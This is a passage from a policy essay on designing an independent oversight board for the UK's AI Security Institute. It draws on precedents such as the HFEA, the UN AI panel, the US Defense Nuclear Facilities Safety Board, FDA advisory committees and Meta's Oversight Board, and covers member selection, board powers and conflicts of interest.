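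British fertility law sets quotas instead. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, its chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups.

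On a board of 12 with a lay chair and deputy, the rule would leave exactly four of the other ten seats for insiders. On an AI board, those four could be three machine learning researchers and a scientist from another hazardous field. The remaining eight members, including the chair and deputy, could be a lawyer, an ethicist, two people from civil society, a worker whose job AI affects and three members of the public.

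The fertility rule is easy to check, and it prevents a profession from controlling its own overseer. But "lay" in the Act means only that someone is outside the field, so past chairs include a legal scholar, Ruth Deech, and a historian, Lisa Jardine. A minister could follow the rule without appointing anyone who has worried about losing a job to a machine. The authority has staff who inspect clinics and explain the science to members. An oversight board with a lay majority would need a few technical staff of its own, since it would otherwise have to rely on the safety body for explanations.

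### Five ways to choose members

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by a minister | An elected politician takes responsibility for the choice | The minister may also run the safety body and prefer friendly members |
| Open call for applications | It reaches people whom officials do not know | Someone still has to choose among the applicants |
| Nomination by outside bodies | A minister cannot easily keep out a critic | Someone must decide which bodies may nominate, and they may send loyal insiders |
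| Choice by sitting members | The government cannot change the board's character by itself | Members tend to choose people like themselves |
| Lot | Nobody can pack the seats | Most people decline, and those chosen need training |

Companies that have set up AI ethics boards have combined some of these methods. Axon, which makes Tasers, appointed the first members of its board directly. Meta created a special committee to choose the first members of its Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. A committee of the board now proposes new members, and anyone may suggest a candidate. Letting members choose their successors makes sense at a company, where the main threat to independence is the management. A publicly funded board also has to answer to voters, so its members should not choose their own successors.

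Size and pay affect who can serve. Company boards have had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can include more kinds of experience, but its discussions tend to be less productive. On a small board, a single conflict of interest matters more. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. If a safety body paid its board members nothing, a professor could probably still serve during working hours, but a call-centre worker could not.

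Random selection works best for the lay seats. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of MPs commissioned to discuss how the country should cut emissions, sent letters to 30,000 households to recruit about 110 people. The organisers then balanced the group by age, education and other characteristics. People who agree to take part are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours, but no minister or company has chosen them. An oversight board would need only two or three members chosen this way.

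The Oxford paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests separating expertise from representation. The panel would assess research on AI, not oversee a safety body. A central committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. People currently employed by a company or government, or paid substantially to consult for one, could not join it, but former employees could. The UN Secretary-General's office would propose the experts, and a council of 40 member states would approve them. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to either.

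The most useful part of this design for a safety body is that people from companies can explain the technology without voting on the conclusions. The ban on government employees is also valuable. It would have excluded at least the head of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser from AISI's original advisory board. But the proposal leaves civil society outside the committee that writes the report. The civil society council could add a dissenting footnote only if all its members agreed, so a single member could block one.

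No single selection method is good enough for every seat. A reasonable combination would be an open call with published criteria, a selection panel that the minister does not control, and outside nominations for the worker and civil society seats. The minister could make the formal appointments but would have to give public reasons for rejecting anyone on the panel's list. Sitting members could advise on which skills the board lacks but would not choose new members.

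### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN recently held a large open call for members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the panel in the Oxford proposal, it assesses research and does not oversee a safety body, so its lessons for oversight boards are limited to how the UN chose the members and what the public can find out about them.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asked the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The UN chose 19 women and 21 men. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, they serve for three years without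 pay.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the Inquirer reported that a US diplomat complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint is partly fair, because although the criteria were public, they included "an interdisciplinary perspective" and geographical balance, which leave much to the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

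The Assembly also voted on all 40 people at once. Ukraine objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his reported role in managing a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, so it abstained. A parliament that approves an oversight board should vote on each member separately.

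Ties to industry also drew criticism. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Under the Oxford rule, none of the four could have sat on the central committee, though they could have joined working groups.

The Assembly requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, contained no declarations of individual members' interests, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that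 these omissions were not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, as the article disclosed.

The critics, Tucker and colleagues, compared how three other bodies handle declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a standing committee reviews the declarations in confidence. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues preferred a public database like the European agency's, and they also wanted a permanent committee with rules on recusal.

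*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into its AI panel's links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. An oversight board should publish its candidates' declarations of interests with the shortlist, while there is still time to choose someone else. Some good candidates would withdraw rather than reveal their finances. The UN had 65 applicants for each seat, so it could lose a few and still have plenty to choose from. A national board that needs a biologist with security clearance may have only a handful of candidates, so it could publish the source and approximate value of each interest instead of exact sums.

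## What powers make a board's findings count?

A safety body can ignore even a well-chosen board if the board can only give opinions. Suppose a board member had questioned the open internet access in AISI's cyber tests before the July 2026 incident. Whether AISI then changed the tests would have depended partly on what the board could do next.

A board can have any of eight powers, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

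| Power | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Staff hear an outside view before they decide | Members lend their names to decisions they may not have influenced |
| To see documents | The board can check what staff tell it | Staff time, and a higher risk of leaks |
| To question staff | The board learns things that nobody wrote down | Staff may become guarded, or fear their managers' reaction |
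| To commission its own review | The board gets evidence the body did not collect | Money, time and access to models that developers may refuse |
| To publish without permission | Parliament and the public learn what the board thinks | A mistaken criticism can do unfair damage |
| To require a reasoned reply | The body has to decide, and defend its decision | Staff time, and a temptation to recommend only what the body will accept |
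| To refer a matter to the legislature or auditor | Someone with more power hears about it | The dispute becomes political, and frequent referrals lose their force |
| To block a decision | The body cannot go ahead | Delay, and a board that shares the blame for the outcome |

A board's stronger powers, such as blocking a test, depend on weaker ones, such as seeing the test plan, because a board that cannot see the plan will not know when to object.

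### Consultation, documents and staff

Consultation is a weak power because the organisation that wants advice can usually choose its advisers. The Hanford Advisory Board had advised American officials for more than 30 years on cleaning up a contaminated nuclear site in Washington state. Its members represented environmental groups, tribal nations, unions and local governments, and local groups nominated their own representatives. In August 2026 the Department of Energy announced that the federal government would choose all the members of a smaller board, as Cary reported in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department described the change as modernisation, but a workers' safety group called it a power grab.

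The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has much stronger powers. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons and stores radioactive waste. It has about 110 staff and keeps inspectors at five of the ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). DNFSB is probably the closest precedent for an oversight board, because the department regulates the safety of the sites it runs, much as AISI sets the rules for its own tests.

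The law gives DNFSB access to people as well as documents, and a dispute in 2026 shows why it needs both. The department's nuclear weapons agency stopped letting DNFSB's staff listen to a regular call where sites discuss safety problems, and sent them the slides instead. In a letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) complained that the slides left out details that mattered for safety. An AI board would have a similar problem if it received AISI's test reports but could not talk to the testers.

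DNFSB can also open its own investigations. After workers raised concerns about components that keep nuclear weapons safe during assembly, it formally investigated and identified 19 possible improvements. An AI board with this power could pay another laboratory to repeat a disputed test. It could also have chosen who reviewed the July incident.

### Publishing without permission

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise America's nuclear regulator, gained the right to publish because of a letter that officials tried to keep secret. In June 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that it did not have enough evidence to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission kept the letter from the public and approved construction two months later, as George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984). In 1957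 Congress gave the committee a legal basis and made its reports on reactor licences public.

A published finding is useful when a board cannot act itself, because it lets others act. Trade unions could make their case against the reactor's permit only because people outside the commission had learned of the experts' doubts. The unions lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and the reactor went ahead.

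The advisory committee still cannot control how much the regulator involves it. In May 2025 the president ordered the regulator to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. In a September 2026 letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the regulator was asked what part the advisory committee had played in 27 sets of rule changes, which suggests that its advice on some of them was not public.

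In 2019 England's West Midlands Police and the region's elected police commissioner set up a data ethics committee, which advises on the force's data projects and publishes its papers. One project was an AI tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 Wired reported, in *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed*, that the developers had found a coding error that made the tool much less accurate than they had believed. The committee's experts unanimously rejected the tool. Although the committee can only advise, the public learned of the error from its papers.

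It is harder to show that the ethics committee stopped the tool, because the developers had already found the error and might have abandoned the project anyway. Marion Oswald, the law professor who chaired the committee, draws lessons from it in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022). She argues that police use of AI needs clear law, ethical and scientific standards, and accountability at every level, so an ethics committee is not enough on its own. She knows the committee better than any outsider, but she is also assessing her own work. The committee's minutes can show that a proposal changed after its advice, but not what the force would have done without that advice.

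### Comply or explain in practice

Under a comply-or-explain rule, an organisation must either follow a recommendation or publicly explain why it refuses. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot fine the Department of Energy or give it orders, but the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out how the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
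| DNFSB sends the secretary a draft for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| DNFSB publishes the recommendation and invites public comments | Promptly after the secretary receives it |
| The secretary accepts or rejects it in writing | 45 days after publication, or 90 if DNFSB agrees |
| If the secretary rejects any of it, DNFSB reaffirms or revises it | None |
| The secretary makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to Congress | 30 days after hearing from DNFSB |
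| The secretary sends DNFSB a plan for whatever the department has accepted | 90 days after publishing the final decision, or 135 with an explanation to Congress |
| The department completes the plan | One year, or it must explain the delay to Congress |

If the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it sends its recommendation to the President, who decides whether to accept it. The Secretary of Energy can report to the President and Congress that a recommendation is impracticable for budgetary reasons.

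A Library of Congress history, *DNFSB*, describes the board's authority in its first 20 years as "effectively action-forcing". The department first rejected one of the board's recommendations in September 2019, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2019).

That recommendation concerned buildings in South Carolina where the department handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. DNFSB feared that an accident could expose many people to very high doses of radiation. The department replied that its existing safety programmes gave adequate protection and that the recommendation would duplicate work already under way, according to a letter quoted by SRS Watch. The Department of Energy (2020) published its final decision exactly a year after DNFSB issued the recommendation. The decision went against DNFSB, but the rule served its purpose because anyone could read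 both arguments.

An agency can take longer to accept a recommendation than to reject one. In 2020 DNFSB advised the Department of Energy not to go ahead with planned changes to its nuclear safety rules. The department asked for another 45 days to reply (Leone, 2020, *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation*). DNFSB reaffirmed and revised its advice in June 2021, and the department reported its final decision to Congress that October. By October 2024 the department had completed 11 of the 17 steps in its plan (Department of Energy, 2026), and in July 2026 DNFSB was still waiting for the rest.

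This process would be far too slow for AI. Even if the department met every deadline without an extension, about 17 months could pass between DNFSB's draft and the finished work. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about twentyfold at the four-month doubling rate AISI estimated in April 2026. A safety body should probably reply within a month, or within a few days if someone is at risk.

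### When the overseen body does neither

A comply-or-explain rule relies on the organisation doing one or the other, but in the first half of 2026 the Department of Energy often did neither. A letter to Congress from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lists eight requests for access that the department refused, including some for information it had shared for years. The department answered three of DNFSB's formal requests for reports, and met none of the commitments then due on recommendations it had accepted. In April DNFSB asked the energy secretary to explain by 30 May how he would resolve these problems. He had not replied by 10 July.

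Without the missing information, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear weapons from stray current at a plant in Texas.

The department describes its cooperation more favourably, but for an earlier period. It says it gave DNFSB more than 3,000 documents and took part in 12 meetings or briefings in the year to September 2025. It justified some of the 2026 refusals by saying the material was internal, concerned decisions not yet made, or fell outside DNFSB's remit. An AI safety body could say the same about almost any test plan, so the founding rules should give the board access to drafts.

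DNFSB used its next power, referral to the legislature, and told Congress that many of the 2026 refusals were inconsistent with an existing agreement on how DNFSB and the department would work together. Congress had directed them to write that agreement in 2021, after an earlier dispute over access. Referral had helped then, but it works only for as long as the legislature keeps paying attention.

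By July 2026, DNFSB also had only one of the five members it should have, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The President nominates members and the Senate confirms them, but the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) found in November that the Senate had received no nominations for the empty seats. DNFSB officials told the GAO that without a quorum of three, the board could not issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its staff could continue their technical work, but the reply procedure could not start without a formal recommendation.

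If the safety body misses the deadline for answering a recommendation, the oversight board's rules should send the recommendation automatically to a parliamentary committee, marked as unanswered. If seats on the board are empty, the rules should let the remaining members keep the power to demand replies, because otherwise a government could remove that power by not filling the seats.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

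Boards like to report how often the organisations they advise agree with them. The best figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs and medical devices but does not have to follow the votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action matched the committee's advice 78% of the time. In three out of four disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee. It was also more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

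The 78% agreement rate may overstate the committee's influence on the FDA, because some agreement would happen by chance. If each said yes to three products in four and decided independently, they would still agree about 63% of the time. They also look at the same trials, so two competent groups should often reach the same conclusion. The FDA may even influence the committee, because its staff choose the questions and publish their own analysis before the committee votes.

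A board's findings can be useful even when the agency it advises doesn't follow them. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 by a faster route that the committee had not considered, and three committee members resigned. The committee's public vote still gave doctors and insurers a good reason to be sceptical of the drug.

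The tritium buildings show both problems over a longer period. In DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019), the board complained that it had raised concerns about the buildings since 1992. The department had usually improved its safety controls in response, then let people downgrade them some years later. A count of accepted advice would have recorded each improvement as a success. After formally rejecting the 2019 recommendation, the department still worked on safety upgrades at the site, and DNFSB asked for yearly progress reports. The recommendation may therefore have achieved more than some of the advice the department accepted.

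A safety body could produce better evidence of its board's influence with little extra work. Before the board advises on a decision, staff would write down what they intend to do and why, and give the board's secretary a sealed copy. If AISI later accepted 16 of 20 recommendations but had already planned 12 of them, the board could claim to have changed four decisions, not 16. The board should check those four again two years later, in case staff have quietly reversed them.

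Even this would miss some of the board's influence, because staff who expect hard questions may drop a weak proposal before the board sees it. A board that changes very few decisions could therefore be either useless or very effective, and someone would have to read the files to find out which.

### A body that could only judge answers

One proposal relies almost entirely on the power to publish. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes putting three questions to AI companies, governments and investors. The questions are who inside the organisation can stop something dangerous, and who answers for letting it go ahead; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

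An adequate answer would have to name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested. These requirements are meant to make answers hard for a communications department to write. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop could still pass by admitting it.

An independent body of five to seven members would judge the organisation's answers. It would publish each answer and say, with reasons, whether it was adequate. The organisation would see the judgement before publication, and the body would print the organisation's response unchanged. The body could not fine anyone, certify a system as safe or stop anything. Members would serve for three years, and only their fellow members could remove them. AI companies and investors would pay for the body through a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%.

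Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with Sweden's Council on Legislation, in which senior judges give a public opinion on a bill before parliament votes. Parliament can still pass a bill that the judges advise against, but the public can know that it did so.

Besides relying on publicity, the proposal would later give each AI company an independent on-site supervisor with authority to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability. At that stage, only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop, which would give it a small share in the power to block.

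The four requirements would be quite demanding for AISI. Its report on the July incident could supply a date, a number (how long staff took to end the tests) and a stop that somebody had actually used. It would also have to name the person who had accepted the risk of open internet access. But an answer can meet all four and still be bad. AISI could name the person responsible for an outdated rule without anyone noticing that the rule was outdated, so a board of scientists would have to judge the rule itself.

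Publicity also works best on organisations that mind being embarrassed, and the energy secretary's silence in 2026 suggests that some do not. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence. They list 50 older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as proof that their design would work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

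### The Meta Oversight Board

In July 2026, two members of Meta's Oversight Board argued for giving outside oversight of AI companies binding powers. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes that a company should have to follow an outside body's decisions on specific matters and reply publicly to its other recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos also argue that the company should not be able to take back the body's funding, and that the body's members should serve fixed terms. They want the body to judge the company by standards that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient.

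Their own board works in a similar way. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must obey. It can only make recommendations on wider matters, such as what Meta's rules should say. Yoshino and Lemos report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". This is the board's own count, and it has the same weakness as the FDA figures. It doesn't show how much of a partly adopted recommendation Meta carried out, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

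The binding decisions are better evidence of influence, because some of them made Meta act against its wishes. For example, it had to restore a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. But 200 decisions is very few for a company whose users post billions of items a day. Meta gave the board binding power over individual posts but kept control of its own rules. In January 2025 it rewrote its hateful conduct policy in what the board later called a hasty departure from Meta's normal procedure.

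A board also needs good information to use a binding power well. Facebook's Oversight Board could overrule the company when it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, but Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, and the board could not compel it to respond.

Some of the criticism comes from a founding member, who points out in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Meta chose many of the first members, the writer included, and remains the board's only source of money. The writer also thinks that the board has too many lawyers and too few members from outside North America and Europe, and that oversight that waits for individual complaints is too slow for AI, but still defends the board as a working model, mainly because its decisions bind Meta. All three writers have served on the board, so their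 favourable conclusions deserve some caution.

The author suggests that the board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors, so that managers could not filter it. This would also suit a public body well, and an AI oversight board could have the right to present its report to a parliamentary committee.

### What changes when the overseen body is public

The case for a general power to block decisions is weaker in government than at Meta, whose Oversight Board can overrule a company that nobody elected. A government board with that power could overrule a minister, whom voters can remove.

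Blocking can also make people less safe. If a board holds up a test of a new model for two weeks, the developer might release the model before the test happens.

A narrow power to block tests still makes sense where they could hurt people who never agreed to take part. After an incident like the one in July 2026, the board's chair could suspend similar tests for up to 14 days. Only the full board could extend the suspension, and it would have to publish its reasons. A minister could overrule the board only in writing, with reasons sent to Parliament. The board should also have the final say over its reports' conclusions, subject to the rules on secrets.

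For everything else, comply or explain suits a public body better than a company, because Parliament can write the duty to reply into law and question a minister who ignores it. The reply should come from whoever can act on the recommendation. AISI's director can change how a test works, but only a minister can increase AISI's budget or ask Parliament for legal powers over developers.

Unlike a company such as Meta, a government with a majority in Parliament can also usually escape oversight by repealing the law that requires it. Since AISI has no law of its own, its duty to reply would probably begin as a ministerial promise, which a later minister could withdraw without a vote. The promise would still be useful for the first year or two, while the board and AISI learn which deadlines are realistic. Parliament could then put those that work into an Act.

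## How do AI companies come to influence the overseers?

The more power an oversight board has, the more an AI company gains from having sympathetic members on it. A board that can make AISI publish a withheld result or repeat a test can affect how ministers and customers see a company's model.

The classic account of why companies tend to win such contests is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A few companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, so they have good reason to organise and lobby, while few of the millions of people who each lose a little do the same. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways mostly carried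 freight too far for trucks to compete.

Stigler's theory predicts who will try to influence a board, but critics can use it to explain any decision that a company likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. AI companies may have been pleased when ministers dropped bias from AISI's remit in 2025. Under this test, the change would count as capture only if it harmed the public and companies had worked for it.

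This standard is fair for accusing someone but too demanding for conflict-of-interest rules, which have to work before anyone knows whether a member will favour a company.

### Money

Money can reach board members as salaries, shares, consultancy fees, research grants or donations to their charities. The best evidence on whether it changes votes comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees, whose members declare their interests.

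Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times those of members with no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of siding with the company, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

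FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press summary of the study, adds that members who had received speaking or similar fees from both were less likely to favour the company than members with no ties. Perhaps members paid by several companies depend less on any one of them.

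A company may also choose advisers who already like its products, in which case the payment reflects their opinion and does not cause it. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, tried to account for this by using 21 years of data to compare each person's votes when they had ties with their votes when they did not. Her summary in the American Economic Association conference programme *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026) reports that ties to the company made a favourable vote 15 percentage points more likely, while ties to competitors made no difference. The bias appeared mainly in votes on questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale.

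*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' ties affect votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite relationship under a broader one. These studies don't support a single figure for the effect, but money from one interested company probably does shift some votes.

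The reassuring result about members with ties to several companies may not carry over to AI. A drug company often loses sales when a competitor's drug reaches the market, so the biases of a member with ties to both companies may cancel out. AI developers also compete for customers, but they all benefit from short tests and reports that disclose little. A member who consults for three developers might judge a dispute about one model fairly and still be biased on whether AISI should publish failures.

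Civil society members can also have financial ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of these meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The FDA's form has a section for such ties headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups.

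Checks on who funds a campaign group should therefore also cover university centres and company founders who give through a foundation. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were but did not test whether they changed anyone's vote.

If a member becomes gentler towards a company after its grant to them begins, while colleagues who read the same files do not, the grant is probably influencing the member. If the member criticises the company as often as colleagues do, that is evidence against such influence. But a board will rarely have enough votes to tell. Twelve members voting on 30 evaluations a year would need almost 44 years to produce as many votes as Pham-Kanter studied.

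### Future jobs and the ARIA case

Members can also favour a company that has never paid them, because they hope to work there. Researchers could test for this by comparing the decisions of members who later joined developers with those of colleagues who did not. If those who joined developers were unusually lenient in their last year on the board, the hope of a job may have influenced them. If they were at least as strict as their colleagues, the companies may have hired them for their competence.

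The case of Matt Clifford, the founding chair of ARIA, shows how hard it is to manage a conflict of interest once someone has a job offer. The science minister, Chris McDonald, gave the government's account in a letter to the Commons science committee.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to McDonald (2026). They assessed whether he could remain chair of ARIA, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody could use information from that role to help the company.

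Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) describes the job as managing the company's relations with governments outside North America. Chi Onwurah objected on 4 September, and asked in a House of Commons letter whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to solve.

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. That day the Business and Trade Committee asked, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), what criteria officials had used and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look to the public.

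His resignation did not end the conflict immediately. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald listed five rules for this period:

- Clifford should withdraw from discussions and decisions that could affect the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
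- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford should take no part in discussing possible ones.
- He should not use his position, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

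ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these safeguards, and its chief executive had to brief the rest of the board.

The ban on partnerships is the strongest rule because nobody has to recognise a conflict for it to work. Most of the other rules depend on Clifford or ARIA's staff noticing a problem. The fortnightly reports went to the department that had approved the original arrangement, but an independent board would have been a better recipient. McDonald did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, although he asked officials to look at strengthening the process.

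The letters also omit the date when Clifford and Anthropic began discussing the job, though they give the date when officials learned of it. A person's incentives can change as soon as job talks start, so a senior member should have to report the talks at that point.

The published letters contain no evidence that ARIA changed a decision to favour Anthropic, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. One way to check would be to compare ARIA's grants and partnerships before and after the job talks began. Even without capture, Clifford could not have done both jobs fully while staying out of every decision where they conflicted.

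### Ian Hogarth's terms

The government had required more of AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, when he took up the post in June 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he had investments in four companies within AISI's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, an AI company that officials considered outside AISI's scope.

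The terms fixed the sale prices at their June 2023 level. A stake worth £100,000 when he started and £300,000 when he sold it would have brought him £100,000. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including his own decisions.

Hogarth also agreed to withdraw from procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and to keep AISI's private information from his outside businesses. He kept his job at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.

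These terms dealt with Hogarth's conflict better than recusal dealt with Clifford's, because selling shares removes a financial interest that recusal would leave in place. But Hogarth's conflict was easier to solve, since he could sell his shares and still be an investor, while Clifford would have had to give up one of his jobs. Hogarth's published terms do not restrict the jobs he can take after leaving, though general government rules might.

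### Dependence on companies for access and information

A safety body can come to depend on a company even if none of its staff or overseers has a personal interest in the company. AISI depends on developers for unreleased models, as the 2026 dispute over access showed. Even without a threat from a developer, staff may soften a sentence because they want the next model to arrive on time, and each change can look too small to argue about.

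An oversight board could check whether AISI softens its reports on closed models because it depends on their developers for access. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, so the board could take ten reports on open-weight models and ten on closed models with similar test results, remove the names, and ask outsiders how serious the findings in each report sound. If the reports on closed models sounded milder, dependence might be the reason. But developers of closed models can also fix faults before publication, so the board should compare the first drafts with the published versions too.

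A damaging report on a developer, published just before the safety body needed access to that developer's next model, would be good evidence against this influence. A single example would not prove much, since staff might be more cautious in their other reports that year.

Recusal cannot solve this problem, because the whole organisation depends on the developer. A legal right to test models would help more. The board also needs its own evidence, or it will depend indirectly on the same companies. If its members learn about a new safeguard only from the developer's presentation, they will probably ask the questions the developer has prepared them to ask.

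### A shared outlook

The legal scholar James Kwak describes a less visible kind of influence in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view when it comes from people they identify with, admire or know socially. Before the 2008 crisis, many American financial regulators respected bankers and thought about finance in the same way, so they did not need bribes to accept bankers' ideas.

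These conditions are common in AI. AISI's early senior recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. People who move between developers, safety bodies and research charities go to the same conferences and often have friends at several of these organisations.

Many people at AI companies worry about catastrophic risks, and a board member with an industry background might share that worry and press AISI to test for those risks more thoroughly. But the same member might also assume that companies will build more powerful models whatever happens, and so never ask whether a release should go ahead. They might also consider only whether a company follows its own safety policy, not whether the policy is adequate.

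This kind of influence is hard to assess with Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company may benefit from a shared outlook that it did nothing to create. A board could then consistently serve companies' interests without anyone being able to prove that the companies intended it.

Researchers could test whether a developer's status influences overseers by giving two groups of potential board members the same test result, attributed to a famous developer for one group and an unknown company for the other. If the first group recommended gentler treatment, admiration for the developer would be a likely cause. Similar answers from both groups would be evidence against this effect, though the groups might still share assumptions that favour all developers.

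A board and a company may agree because both are right, so agreement alone is not suspicious. It should cause more concern when they agree on whose safety should come first than when they agree on a fact that outsiders can check, such as how a safeguard works.

### The case for people from the laboratories

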